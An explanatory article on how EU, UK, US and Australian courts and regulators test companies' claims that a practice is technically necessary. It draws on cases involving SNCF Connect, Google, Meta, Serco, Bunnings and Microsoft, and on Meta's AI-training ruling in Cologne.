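# How regulators test developers' claims that a practice is technically necessary

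## What a claim of technical necessity says and the legal tests it faces

A necessity claim is a company's statement that it cannot achieve a stated purpose, such as security, privacy or engine protection, without a particular practice. Companies make such claims when the practice harms something the law protects, such as customers' personal data, rivals' access to a market or clean air. Carmakers have claimed that software that turns down emission controls is necessary, and phone companies have said the same of the conditions they set for other firms' apps. Companies that train the most capable AI models now cite safety as the reason for some limits on what they release and disclose. Courts and regulators have to decide whether such claims are true, usually knowing less about the technology than the company does. The outcome depends on the evidence and on what the law requires someone to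 prove.

### The compulsory title on French rail tickets

SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, used to make every buyer tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". An association called Mousse complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, that a railway does not need a passenger's title to sell a ticket. The CNIL closed the complaint in March 2021, reasoning that the company needed the title to perform its contract with the passenger because people ordinarily use titles in commercial letters. Mousse asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul that decision, and the court referred questions of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

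In *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2025), the CJEU ruled against the railway. The judges accepted that a railway has to communicate with its passengers and may want to do so politely, but said it could use gender-neutral greetings. SNCF Connect appeared to use such greetings already, and a passenger who ticked the wrong title apparently got the same journey. At the hearing, the company gave another reason for asking passengers for their titles, which was that some night trains have carriages reserved for one gender and some disabled passengers need personal assistance. The Court answered that the company could ask only those passengers.

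In July 2025 the Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's decision. It held in *Association Mousse* (2025) that an optional box would have let the company address customers in the form many of them expect. It also found nothing in the file suggesting that a ticket without a title makes a passenger harder to identify. SNCF Connect had by then told the court it would stop collecting titles completely by November 2025.

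The CNIL and the two courts were looking at the same form. They parted over how much the word "necessary" demands.

### The parts of the claim

Four things have to be pinned down before anyone can test a necessity claim: the practice, the stated purpose, the level of performance that the purpose requires, and the assertion that no acceptable alternative reaches that level. In symbols, let s(d) stand for how well a design d serves the purpose, and L for the required level. The claim that a practice P is necessary then means:

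s(P) ≥ L, and s(d) < L for every acceptable alternative d.

Companies tend to be clear about the purpose but vague about L. The word "acceptable" is also ambiguous, since a company may call an alternative unacceptable because it is too expensive, too slow or just unwelcome.

A developer's justification must address the practice that the regulator is challenging. Google licensed its Play Store and Search app only to phone makers who promised not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. It argued that this promise was needed to keep Android devices compatible with one another. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, rejected the defence. According to the CJEU's summary of that reasoning in *Google LLC and Alphabet Inc v European Commission* (2026), the European Commission had never objected to compatibility rules for phones that carried Google's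 apps, which were all that Google's defence addressed. It objected to Google closing the market to devices that did not carry the apps. The CJEU agreed that the General Court was entitled to reject Google's justifications, according to SCL's *CJEU upholds Google’s €4.1 billion fine in competition law case*, a note from a society of technology lawyers.

### Useful and necessary

To show that a practice is necessary, a company has to compare it with the next best design. Much of the evidence that companies offer compares the practice only with doing nothing. It can show that the practice is useful, because something gets worse without it, but not that it is necessary.

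The CJEU distinguishes necessary processing from merely helpful processing under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent only on listed grounds, one of which is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract. The processing must be "objectively indispensable", in the words of the Court's English press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), and the company must be able to show why the main object of the contract would fail without it. The Court, drawing on its 2023 ruling about Meta's personalised services, considers it irrelevant that the contract mentions the processing or that the processing helps. It also refused to count in the railway's favour the passengers' right to object afterwards to the use of their title, which has no bearing on whether the railway needed to use it.

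A company may claim that it must do X or that it cannot do Y. SNCF Connect made the first kind of claim, and one workable alternative was enough to defeat it. A company that makes the second kind has already named the alternative, so the argument is about that single design.

Google made a claim of this kind about Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched in Italy JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, saying at first that only media and messaging apps were compatible because no template existed for an app like Enel's. Later it cited security and the need to allocate its staff and money sensibly. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

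According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a dominant company may refuse access if granting it would compromise the security or integrity of its platform, or if access is impossible for other technical reasons. Otherwise it must build the template within a reasonable time, and may charge for the work where appropriate. Difficulty alone does not excuse a refusal, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in its account of the ruling, but it can justify a longer wait. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which explain how the Commission applies the EU ban on abuse of a dominant position, also accept delays caused by a staff shortage that the company cannot quickly fix or by outside constraints such as regulation. Google had resolved the JuicePass problem by the time of the judgment, according to a Reuters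 story, Business Standard's *Google loses fight on Android Auto access* (2025), so the obstacle was at least not permanent.

### How the definition of the purpose decides the case

A company that gets to define its own purpose can write the practice it is defending into that purpose, which rules out all alternatives before anyone has examined them. Suppose SNCF Connect had said that its purpose was to address each customer as Monsieur or Madame. Collecting customers' titles would then be necessary by definition. If the purpose is to write to customers politely, a neutral greeting will do, even though the facts are the same.

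The law limits which purposes a company can rely on when it claims necessity. For the contract ground in the GDPR, judges look to the main object of the contract, which for a train ticket is a train journey. The "legitimate interests" ground gives the company more freedom because a wide range of interests can qualify. But the company must tell people what the interest is when it collects their data, which makes it harder to find a better reason after a complaint. In competition law, the European Commission accepts public interest aims only if they are "genuine and objectively defined", meaning set by legislation, official guidance or an impartial standards process. It also warns against pretexts. The EU courts have held since the 1990s that it is not a dominant company's role to drive out rival products because it considers them dangerous.

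A narrow purpose also limits what data the company can justify collecting. The company had a real reason to ask the gender of people who travelled in reserved carriages on night trains, but it asked every passenger, which this reason could not justify.

### A worked example

How fully a practice must achieve its purpose can be as decisive as the purpose itself. A hypothetical payment service refuses logins from any phone whose owner has altered the operating system, and the company says security requires the ban. Engineers have proposed two other designs. All numbers in this example are invented.

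| Design | Attacks stopped, per 100 | Cost per customer per year | Honest customers locked out, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ban altered phones (the contested practice) | 98 | €1 | 400 |
| B: require a hardware key on altered phones | 96 | €4 | 50 |
| C: send a code by text message | 90 | €2 | 10 |

If the service needs to stop 90 attacks in 100, the ban is unnecessary because Design C meets that target and locks out 10 people instead of 400.

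If the required level is 95, design B qualifies but C does not, so the answer depends on whether B's cost is acceptable. For every 10,000 customers, moving from A to B costs €30,000 more a year and spares 350 people from being locked out, or about €86 per person. A judge who disregards cost will find the ban unnecessary, while one who gives weight to it might rule either way.

If the required level is 98, only the ban meets it. The company can always get this result by setting the required level at whatever its own design achieves, so a reviewer should ask where the number came from. The claim looks much weaker if the company accepts 95 in its other products or chose 98 after the complaint was made.

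Suppose the level is still 95, but nobody has run design B at scale and trials put it between 93 and 97. This evidence is inconclusive, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. The company has to drop the ban if it must prove that no alternative reaches 95, but the ban stays if the challenger must prove that B does. Evidence about new technology is often inconclusive because the alternative may not have been built yet.

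In the Android case, Google argued that its restrictions protected its reputation. The Commission suggested that Google could instead use trade marks to reserve the name "Android" for approved devices. Google replied that this would not be enough but, by the CJEU's account, gave no detailed evidence. The General Court treated trade marks as the less restrictive alternative and rejected Google's argument, without requiring proof that they would have worked perfectly.

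### The wording of the main tests

Five tests recur in disputes over necessity claims. Two come from the GDPR and EU competition law. Under EU competition law, a company can avoid a finding of abuse by showing an objective justification, meaning that it had a legitimate reason for its conduct and that the conduct was necessary and proportionate.

In US antitrust law, courts judge most restraints in three steps, which the Supreme Court set out in Ohio v. American Express (2018). The challenger must first show that the restraint harms competition. The company must then show that the restraint also benefits competition. If it does, the challenger can still win by showing that a less harmful restraint could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

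The EU's 2007 vehicle emissions regulation bans defeat devices, which are design elements, usually software, that make emission controls less effective under conditions that occur in normal driving. It exempts devices that protect the engine, but the CJEU interpreted that exemption strictly in *GSMB Invest* (2022). The UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable".

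| Test | Standard | Who must prove what | Does cost excuse the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR necessity | Data "limited to what is necessary"; no less intrusive means could reasonably work as well | The company must be able to demonstrate that it needs the data | Only in so far as the alternative must be reasonable and workable |
| Objective justification, EU competition law | Conduct "objectively necessary to achieve a legitimate aim", with no less restrictive way to achieve it | The authority proves the harm to competition; the dominant company proves the justification | Not if the company relies only on its own commercial interests |
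| Less restrictive alternative, US antitrust law | Whether the benefit "could be reasonably achieved through less anticompetitive means" | The challenger proves harm; the company proves a benefit; the challenger proves the alternative | Often; some appeals courts reject alternatives that cost significantly more |
| Engine protection, EU emissions law | Device needed to avoid immediate engine damage that makes driving dangerous, where "no other technical solution" exists | Someone must establish the need; the CJEU does not name the party | No |
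| Reasonable practicability, UK safety law | Safety "so far as is reasonably practicable" | The prosecutor proves exposure to a risk; the employer proves that it could not reasonably have done more | Yes, if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk |

The EU and US competition tests use similar words, but they put the burden of proof at the last step on different parties. In the payment service example, where design B is somewhere between 93 and 97, a dominant company in Europe would have to show that B falls short, while in an American court the company's critics would have to show that B is good enough. Neither side could prove its case. In practice the contrast is a little weaker, because in Europe the authority often proposes the alternative, as the Commission did with trade marks, and the company then has to explain what is wrong with it.

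The European Commission says the burden falls on the company because the company is "naturally well placed" to disclose why it acted and to show that the reason matters. The Commission will not accept "vague, general and theoretical claims". A dominant company that cannot show necessity can still argue that its conduct brings efficiencies. This argument also involves a test of necessity, because the company must show that the conduct is indispensable to achieving the gains. It must also show that the gains are verifiable, that consumers get a fair share of them, and that the conduct does not eliminate effective competition. The Guidelines bind only the Commission, though national courts and authorities may follow them, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* points out.

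The GDPR test is in one respect easier for companies to pass than it looks, because an alternative counts against the company only if it could reasonably achieve the purpose *as effectively* as the contested practice. Read literally, this makes the performance of the company's own design the standard. Design B stops 96 attacks and the ban stops 98, so B would not count, and the company would pass. But if the company relies on its legitimate interests, the GDPR also requires a court to weigh those interests against the rights of the people affected. The company could still lose at that step because of the 400 locked-out customers.

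A practice can therefore be necessary and still be unlawful. The CJEU set a similar limit on the engine-protection exception. The exception does not cover a device that operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions, even if the device protects the engine, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban. The Court also did not accept the argument that all manufacturers of such diesel cars used similar technology when the authorities approved them. It held that high research costs, expensive parts or more frequent maintenance do not create a need for a defeat device.

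Most claims of technical necessity under UK safety law take the "cannot" form, in which an employer that left out a precaution says it could not reasonably have taken it. Cost is central to that argument but excluded in the emissions cases, so a company could win under one of these laws and lose under the other with the same engineering evidence.

### Three questions for the evidence

Whatever the legal test, the facts in dispute come down to three questions.

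One question is whether the practice exists as the company describes it. Anyone could see the compulsory box on the SNCF Connect website, but in the diesel cases outsiders first had to find out what the software inside the engine controller did. A description can also be accurate but irrelevant, as Google's account of its compatibility rules was.

**Does the practice serve the stated purpose?** If tickets without a title are just as easy to check, collecting titles does not help to identify passengers, and there is no need to look for an alternative. A company's own behaviour is often good evidence here. The drug company AstraZeneca said that the burden of drug-safety reporting justified its conduct. In a 2010 judgment that the European Commission cites, the General Court did not believe this explanation, partly because no internal document supported it and the company had acted differently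 in different EU countries.

The hardest question tends to be whether something else would do as well, because the answer may lie in a product that nobody has built. Sometimes a small change is enough. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, advised that marginal changes to Apple's prompt on app tracking would keep the protection for users. In *Decision 25-D-02 of 31 March 2025* (2025), the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, then found the prompt "neither necessary for nor proportionate with" Apple's privacy aims.

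Courts and regulators have used several kinds of evidence to answer these questions. The simplest is the company's own written justification. They have also compared the contested product with rival products and with what the company does elsewhere. Some have had the alternative built, or have measured what the practice achieves. In technical disputes they have relied on engineering experts, and safety regulators have examined companies' calculations of risk and cost. Investigators with the power to demand internal records have checked what staff wrote before the dispute began. When a single inspection would not settle the matter, authorities have appointed independent monitors and auditors to watch the company over time.

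## Written justifications reviewed by data protection authorities

Under the GDPR, a company that says it needs personal data must be able to demonstrate the need. An authority that receives a complaint can therefore start by asking for the company's reasons and checking whether they justify the data it collects. This review is cheap and requires no laboratory or source code, but it relies mostly on facts supplied by the company.

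### The steps of a review

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a checklist in *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017). The checklist is for lawmakers who propose measures such as police databases, but a company's case for collecting data raises much the same questions. The EDPS notes that EU judges apply the same condition of strict necessity in the commercial sector.

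The reviewer first establishes the purpose. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers "security" too vague, so it asks what exact problem the data will solve and requests facts or statistics showing that the problem exists. One example comes from its work on rules for publishing the names of people who receive EU farm subsidies. The EDPS reasoned that the public would need the names to check how recipients spent the money, but found it "less obvious" that anyone needed them if the aim was only to check how the EU institutions spent their budget.

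Next, the reviewer matches each category of data to the purpose. Suppose an online wine shop asks its customers for the following data (the shop is invented):

| Data | The shop's reason | Possible alternative | What the shop would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | To deliver the wine | None for home delivery | Very little |
| Email address and phone number | To say when the driver will arrive | Either one alone | Why one channel is not enough |
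| Date of birth | To refuse sales to minors | A confirmation that the buyer is over 18 | That the confirmation lets too many minors through |
| Browsing history on other websites | To detect stolen cards | Checks on the card and the address | How much more fraud the history catches |

The shop may need some of this data and not the rest. The EDPS applies the test separately to each part of a measure, including how long an organisation keeps the data and who can see it. The formula for necessity claims given earlier can be adapted to this. If D is all the data that the shop collects for a purpose, s(D) is how well that data serves the purpose and L is the required level, then a category c is necessary only if:

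s(D without c) < L.

The reviewer has to repeat the test after each deletion. The shop can drop either the phone number or the email address, but not both, so each looks unnecessary when tested on its own. The authority rarely has numbers to put into such a formula, so it usually has to judge the company's reasons instead.

The reviewer then lists the alternatives. The EDPS counts an alternative only if it is real and "sufficiently and comparably effective". This test is looser than the CJEU's wording for legitimate interests, and the hardware key in the payment service example would probably pass it. An alternative can also combine several weaker measures, or apply the contested measure to fewer people or for a shorter time. The EDPS does not let an organisation reject an alternative at this stage because it costs more, but the reviewer considers cost later, when weighing the measure's benefits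 against its harm. In a later guide, the EDPS (2020) extended the checklist to eight steps to include this weighing, which may lead to safeguards such as an expiry date.

Finally, the organisation has to explain why it rejected the alternatives. Convenience is not a sufficient reason, so it needs evidence that the alternatives could not solve the problem well enough.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, also has guidelines on contracts with online services. The EDPB suggests asking what the service is, how the company advertises it and what an ordinary user would expect. The Irish authority and the EDPB both applied these questions to Facebook's terms of service and reached opposite conclusions.

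### Was advertising part of the contract?

In April 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook updated its terms of service and told users to accept them or leave. One user complained to the Austrian data protection authority that this was "forced consent". The complaint went to Ireland, where Meta, Facebook's owner, has its European headquarters.

Meta relied on the contract ground, arguing that processing could be necessary without being the only way to perform a contract, and that the parties were free to agree on a service that used a lot of data. According to the final decision of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2022), Meta also said that it could not provide the service described in its terms, which it had written itself, without personalised advertising.

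The Irish commissioner, Helen Dixon, at first proposed to accept Facebook's argument. Her main evidence was the text of the contract. The first heading in its description of the service was "Provide a personalized experience for you", and the paragraph below mentioned ads. She added that public debate had made users well aware of how Facebook earned money. She also cited a 2008 CJEU judgment, *Huber*, under which processing can be necessary if it helps achieve a lawful aim more effectively, even if it goes beyond the minimum. She did not think a data protection authority should decide what makes a contract impossible to perform.

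Nine other national authorities objected, so the dispute went to the EDPB, which overruled Ireland in *Binding Decision 3/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2022).

The EDPB relied largely on the same contract, but it started from the mission statement about building community, which appeared just above the heading Dixon had quoted. Facebook's home page likewise invited people to connect with friends. From this the EDPB concluded that people joined Facebook to communicate, not to receive personalised ads. A company's slogans are weak evidence of what its service requires, and either authority could find a sentence to support its view. The EDPB's better argument was that the terms did not oblige Meta to show users personalised ads, and Meta faced no penalty if it didn't. A user who received only general ads could hardly have accused Meta of breaking the contract.

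The complainant had also submitted a Gallup poll of 1,000 Facebook users in Austria, in which between 1.6% and 2.5% understood that accepting the terms made a contract entitling them to personalised advertising. Dixon gave the poll little weight, and an expert hired by Meta alleged serious flaws in it. The EDPB thought Ireland could have taken it into account as a "supplementary and useful indication" of what users expected. The poll was relevant because the EDPB's test includes the user's expectations, but it could not show what Facebook would be like without personalised ads.

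The Austrian, Polish and Swedish authorities had proposed contextual advertising as an alternative. In this method, the company chooses ads by location, language and the content on the screen without profiling the user. The EDPB found this realistic. It also pointed out that Facebook had once let users choose between a personalised news feed and a chronological one. An advocate general, who advises the CJEU, had taken this as proof that another method was possible.

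The old feed is good evidence of how Facebook can display posts, because Meta had built it and people had used it, but it is no evidence that contextual ads would pay for a free social network. The EDPB did not need to settle that question, because it held that a business model must adapt to the GDPR. Dixon had treated advertising as the core of the bargain with users, so she saw funding the service as part of its purpose.

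The Data Protection Commission had described the essential facts as "simple and not in dispute". It adopted the EDPB's conclusion on 31 December 2022 and fined Meta €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, as the EDPB reported in *Ireland* (2023).

### The equivalent service that no court tested

The CJEU ruled on the same question six months later in a German case. In 2019, the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had prohibited Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and from other companies' websites and apps without proper consent. Meta challenged the decision in a court in Düsseldorf, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

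In *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that processing must be "objectively indispensable" to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. The CJEU later applied this test in a case about French rail tickets. If a contract covers several services that can operate independently, a court must assess each one separately.

The Court then considered the reasons offered for Meta's data collection, for which the evidence varied in quality. One reason was that combining data let people move smoothly between Meta's services. According to the case file, however, people could open a Facebook account without signing up for the other services, each of which had its own user agreement. This was a solid reason to doubt that Facebook needed the other services' data.

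Another reason Meta gave was personalised content. The judges accepted that users find it useful, but thought that Meta could offer them an "equivalent alternative" without it. They did not name such a service, describe how it would work or say how to measure whether it was equivalent. A person who follows hundreds of accounts and reads for ten minutes a day will see different posts in a chronological feed than in a personalised one, even if both feeds contain the same posts, and may find one much less useful. If choosing among posts is a large part of what a social network does, the two feeds are not equivalent, and the Court assumed the answer to the question it had to decide.

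One reply to this objection is that the CJEU interprets the law and leaves the facts to the national court. It said that its view of personalised content was subject to verification by the court in Düsseldorf. Barczentewicz points out in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* that the judges questioned whether a social network needs personalisation but did not rule definitively on it. Another reply is that Meta bore the burden of proof. It is fair to hold the lack of a test against Meta, because Meta could have shown a group of users a feed without personalisation and measured the result, whereas the Bundeskartellamt could not.

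The Düsseldorf court never did the verification, because Meta withdrew its appeal in October 2024. The "equivalent alternative" therefore remains a provisional judgment about a service that no court examined, although the legal test stated with it is binding.

The CJEU accepted network security as a legitimate interest, but told the national court to check whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook to keep Facebook secure. It also doubted that Meta's interest in improving its product could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing and its impact on users. AI developers cite a similar interest when they train models on personal data.

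The Court rejected legitimate interests as a ground for Meta's personalised advertising because users' rights outweighed Meta's interest. It held that people did not reasonably expect such extensive tracking without their consent, even on a free service. It did not find that Meta had a less intrusive way to sell such ads. By the time of the ruling, Meta had moved its advertising from the contract ground to legitimate interests. In October 2023 the EDPB told Ireland to ban the processing on both grounds, according to Whitaker, of the law firm Mills & Reeve.

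### Fingerprints at work and faces in a shop

The Meta decisions depended mostly on what the service was for. In two disputes over biometric data, which identifies people by physical traits, the purposes were clearer and the argument was about the alternatives to using it.

Serco Leisure runs leisure centres in the United Kingdom. From May 2017 it introduced biometric technology at 38 of them to record when employees arrived and left, so that it could pay them correctly, according to the law firm DLA Piper. All 38 used facial recognition and two also scanned fingerprints, according to *Processing biometric data*, by the law firm Bevan Brittan. In February 2024 the ICO, the British data protection authority, ordered Serco and the trusts it worked with to stop. Its notice, *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024), covered the data of more than 2,000 employees.

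Serco said that its earlier methods were open to abuse, that staff made mistakes on sign-in sheets, and that some misused their ID cards. The ICO accepted that an employer may need to record working hours, but not that it needed to use faces or fingerprints to do so. Serco had not shown that abuse was widespread or explained why it could not simply discipline the employees who cheated.

The ICO could reach this result without running a trial of ID cards, because employers across the country, including Serco, had already used them to record attendance. Their weakness was that one person could clock in for another. Cards were probably still accurate enough if the purpose was to pay people correctly. They could not make cheating impossible, but if that was the purpose, Serco would have had to explain why it needed such strict prevention and how far the cards fell short. Its written case contained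 no useful figure for either.

Between November 2018 and November 2021, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in at least 62 stores to look for people it knew from earlier incidents of violence, theft or other misconduct. The system scanned everyone who came in. In 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act, and called facial recognition "the most intrusive option", as DLA Piper's *Australia* (2024) reported. According to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, the Commissioner acknowledged that the technology might reduce violence and theft but considered it disproportionate to scan thousands of people for that purpose.

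Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to look at the matter again. On 4 February 2026 the tribunal reversed the central finding, as Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026), in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*, explain. It held that Bunnings was entitled to collect the images without consent in order to combat serious crime and protect people in its stores. But it upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly notified customers and lacked adequate policies for using the system. The Commissioner did not appeal, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*. (The OAIC is the Commissioner's office.)

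The tribunal had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft at Bunnings, as the law firm Gadens noted in *Facial recognition technology on trial*. It also considered the size and layout of the stores, and the fact that they sell axes, drills and screwdrivers, which people can use as weapons. Bunnings had tried facial recognition in one store for two months before extending it to stores it considered high-risk, according to Pointon Partners' *To Scan or Not to Scan* (2026).

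Bunnings' alternatives were much less clear than Serco's. A leisure centre can give each employee a card, but a shop that wants to recognise a violent customer cannot expect that customer to carry one. Guards can deal with a fight once it starts, but to prevent it by keeping listed people out, they would have to remember every face on the list. Ordinary cameras record what happened, and someone then has to identify the person. These methods all help with shop crime, but whether they help enough depends on how much of it repeat offenders commit and how many of those offenders staff would recognise unaided.

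Bunnings also faced a less demanding legal test. Australia's Privacy Act lets an organisation collect sensitive data without consent if it suspects serious misconduct and "reasonably believes" that it needs the data to take appropriate action, as Pointon Partners explain. Bunnings did not have to prove that facial recognition was the only option, according to Bird & Bird's *Facial recognition and the Privacy Act*, but its belief needed objective support. It could therefore win even if the evidence about guards and cameras was inconclusive. Serco had to show that its practice was in fact necessary, and it lost because its evidence was weak. It might well have lost under the Australian test too, since a belief that cards do not work also needs evidence.

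Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* reports that Bunnings's system took an average of 4.17 milliseconds to delete the data of people who did not match anyone on the list. Such fast deletion made the scanning less intrusive for ordinary customers, and the tribunal gave weight to protections of this kind. However, it does not help to decide whether the scanning was needed or whether guards would have done as well.

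Bunnings won on necessity without the written justification a European authority would expect. The tribunal found that Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the privacy risks, according to the OAIC. But the tribunal held a hearing and had expert evidence on the system, as Pinsent Masons reported. An authority with only the company's 2018 paperwork might have reached a different result on the same facts.

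### What inspectors saw on Bing

An authority can check part of a written account by using the product. In December 2022 the CNIL fined Microsoft's Irish subsidiary €60 million over cookies on its search engine, bing.com. French law requires consent for cookies, which are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, unless they are strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has expressly requested.

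One of Microsoft's cookies had several purposes, including combating advertising fraud, such as fake clicks that advertisers have to pay for. CNIL inspectors examined the site in September 2020 and May 2021. They found that it placed this cookie on their device before they had clicked on anything. When they continued to browse, it placed an advertising cookie, again without asking. The CNIL found that Microsoft should have obtained consent for both.

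The inspectors' record showed when the cookies were placed and whether the visitor had agreed to them, so the CNIL did not have to rely on Microsoft's word for either. The record could not show how much fraud the first cookie prevented, but this mattered little under the French rule. A person who types in a search has asked for results, and a cookie may be unnecessary for providing them even if it is indispensable for protecting advertisers. If the legal test had been whether Microsoft needed the cookie to fight fraud, the CNIL would have had to find out how well Microsoft could detect fake clicks without it, which it could not have learned by visiting the website.

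Some defects in a company's case are visible without an inspection. In the Meta case, the CJEU could not rule on whether research for social good justified the data collection because the German court's request did not explain how it could. The ICO could see from Serco's submissions that the company had no good answer on disciplinary action.

How well a measure performs is harder to judge from documents. The statement that "cards are open to abuse" may be true whether three employees abuse them or three hundred, and the company decides which incidents to count and report. If the company gives no figures, the authority can rule against it because the company bears the burden of proof, as happened to Serco. But such a ruling does not establish how well the cards worked, and a company with a sound reason can lose because it kept poor records. If the company gives figures, the authority needs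 to know how it counted and what it compared them with. For example, a fall in theft after a shop installs facial recognition is weak evidence that the technology was necessary if the shop also hired more guards that month.

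## AI developers' claims about the training data they need

Developers of large language models say they cannot build capable models without personal data, such as social media posts, and they make the same claim about copyrighted works. To test either claim, a reviewer has to know how well a model trained on other data would perform. Whether the data is necessary also depends on how capable the model has to be.

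### The European test for personal data

In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB for a common position on AI models, and the EDPB (2024) replied that December in Opinion 28/2024. Under the Opinion, a developer may rely on legitimate interests to train a model, for example to build a chatbot that assists users. The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, and the usual tests of necessity and balancing then apply.

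In the necessity step, an authority asks whether the data serves the purpose and whether there is a less intrusive way to achieve it. The authority pays particular attention to the amount of personal data. If a model that involves no personal data could also achieve the purpose, personal data is not necessary.

The EDPB suggests checks for a related question, whether a finished model is anonymous. Authorities can ask which sources the developer excluded, what it filtered out, and whether it considered using anonymous data or data with names replaced by codes and, if it rejected those options, why. The same measures may help a developer pass the necessity step even if the model is not anonymous. For instance, a developer that deletes telephone numbers before training has already adopted the less intrusive alternative for that category of data.

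The Opinion is less clear about how good an alternative has to be. In the main text, the EDPB counts alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively". But a footnote quotes an advocate general in the 2008 *Huber* case, who thought it enough for the alternative "to be able to perform adequately". A chatbot trained on less data will probably be a little worse at something, so it might meet the second standard but not the first. Five months after the Opinion, a German court applied the stricter standard when deciding whether Meta could do without its users' posts.

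### Meta's case in Cologne

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts, photos and comments of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, and on their conversations with its AI. Training would start on 27 May. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May for an injunction covering only the public content. The court held a hearing on 22 May and ruled for Meta the next day.

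Meta told the court that it wanted to offer a conversational assistant adapted to regional customs, and that less intrusive data would not be as suitable. The consumer organisation proposed using anonymised data or synthetic data, which a computer generates to imitate real data. It also said that Meta could limit training to people's conversations with its AI. It argued that Meta had to show a need for every piece of data and had not done so.

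The court accepted that Meta had examined synthetic data and found it less suitable, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It also accepted that training only on anonymised data or AI conversations would produce an "inferior product", according to another law firm, BDK Advokati, in *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. Neither firm reports any measurement of how inferior the product would be. The judges also considered scraping other websites, but thought this would be less suitable for learning regional customs and more intrusive, because Meta's safeguards for its own users would not apply.

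This sets the required level at whatever Meta's own design achieves, so the finding does not show whether the alternative would have been good enough for an assistant that helps people plan holidays and write messages, two of the uses Meta described. The purpose was also quite narrow. Local people's posts are an obvious source for an assistant that must know regional customs, though it might learn much the same from local newspapers and posts by users who have agreed to the training.

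The consumer organisation based its argument on single pieces of data, but every post looks unnecessary on its own. Testing the wine shop's phone number and email address separately had the same weakness. The court said that it must not set conditions that are impossible to meet, because the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interests can justify AI training.

A better question is how much of the data Meta needs. If s(n) is the model's score after training on n posts, the developer needs only the smallest n for which:

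s(n) ≥ L.

In an invented example, an assistant scores 60 on a test of regional knowledge when trained on none of the posts, 70 with a tenth of them and 74 with all of them. Meta could leave out nine posts in ten if the required score is 70, but would need them all if it is 74. A developer can estimate how the score changes with the number of posts by training small models on samples of different sizes, although the pattern may be different for a large model.

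### The evidence at the interim stage

The court recognised that Meta bore the burden of proof. Because the proceedings were urgent, Meta only had to show that its claim was more likely true than not. At a full trial, it would have to convince the German court that the claim was true. A claim that the judges thought 60% likely to be true could therefore succeed in May 2025 and fail at a full trial on the same evidence.

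Some of the court's evidence was thin. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) reports that the court relied on statements by a Meta product director and treated them as formal affirmations, which are punishable under German law if false. Pesch, a law professor who strongly criticises the ruling, says the statements did not meet the formal requirements. Her account of the hearing comes from two people who attended, one of them from the plaintiff's side. She does not suggest that the director said anything false. The court cited one of his statements as evidence that users could successfully object to the training, which does not show whether Meta needed their posts.

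The night before the hearing, the Irish authority published a one-page press release about improvements Meta had made to its plans. Pesch objects that the release contained no legal reasoning and cited no provision of the GDPR. A list of safeguards does not show that the training data was needed, though it was reasonable for the judges to take some notice of a regulator that had discussed the project with Meta for months.

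The Hamburg data protection authority, which also spoke at the hearing, supported Meta more directly. According to the judgment, its commissioner accepted in principle that the processing was necessary and had doubts only about especially intrusive data, such as card numbers and vehicle registration plates. Meta responded by promising to remove identifiers, including names, email addresses, telephone numbers and bank details, but faces in photos remained visible, as heise online's *Cologne ruling* reported.

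The judges had no doubt that the posts would help Meta adapt its AI to regional customs. Pesch thinks that probably nobody, including Meta, knew whether social media data would substantially improve the model. If she is right, evidence was missing for the first half of the necessity claim as well as the second. A Meta executive had told Reuters in September 2023 that the company had trained its assistant on public Facebook and Instagram posts, so Meta could have tested whether such posts helped by comparing models trained with and without them.

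According to Pesch, the court suggested at the hearing that Meta delay the training by two or three months or start with data from only one of the two platforms. Meta replied that the second option was impossible. The suggestion arose in a dispute about the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine data from their services, but it was also clearly a less restrictive alternative. An engineer could have testified about what would go wrong if Meta trained on Facebook posts first and added Instagram posts later.

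The judgment is final, as the law firm Loschelder (2025) noted, though a full trial on the merits remained possible. Training began on 27 May, which matters because the court acknowledged that Meta can remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta offered to leave deleted data out of later training runs. The Irish authority asked Meta to report in October 2025 on whether its safeguards were effective and appropriate. Such a report is a useful check on harm to users, but it does not measure how much their posts had improved the AI.

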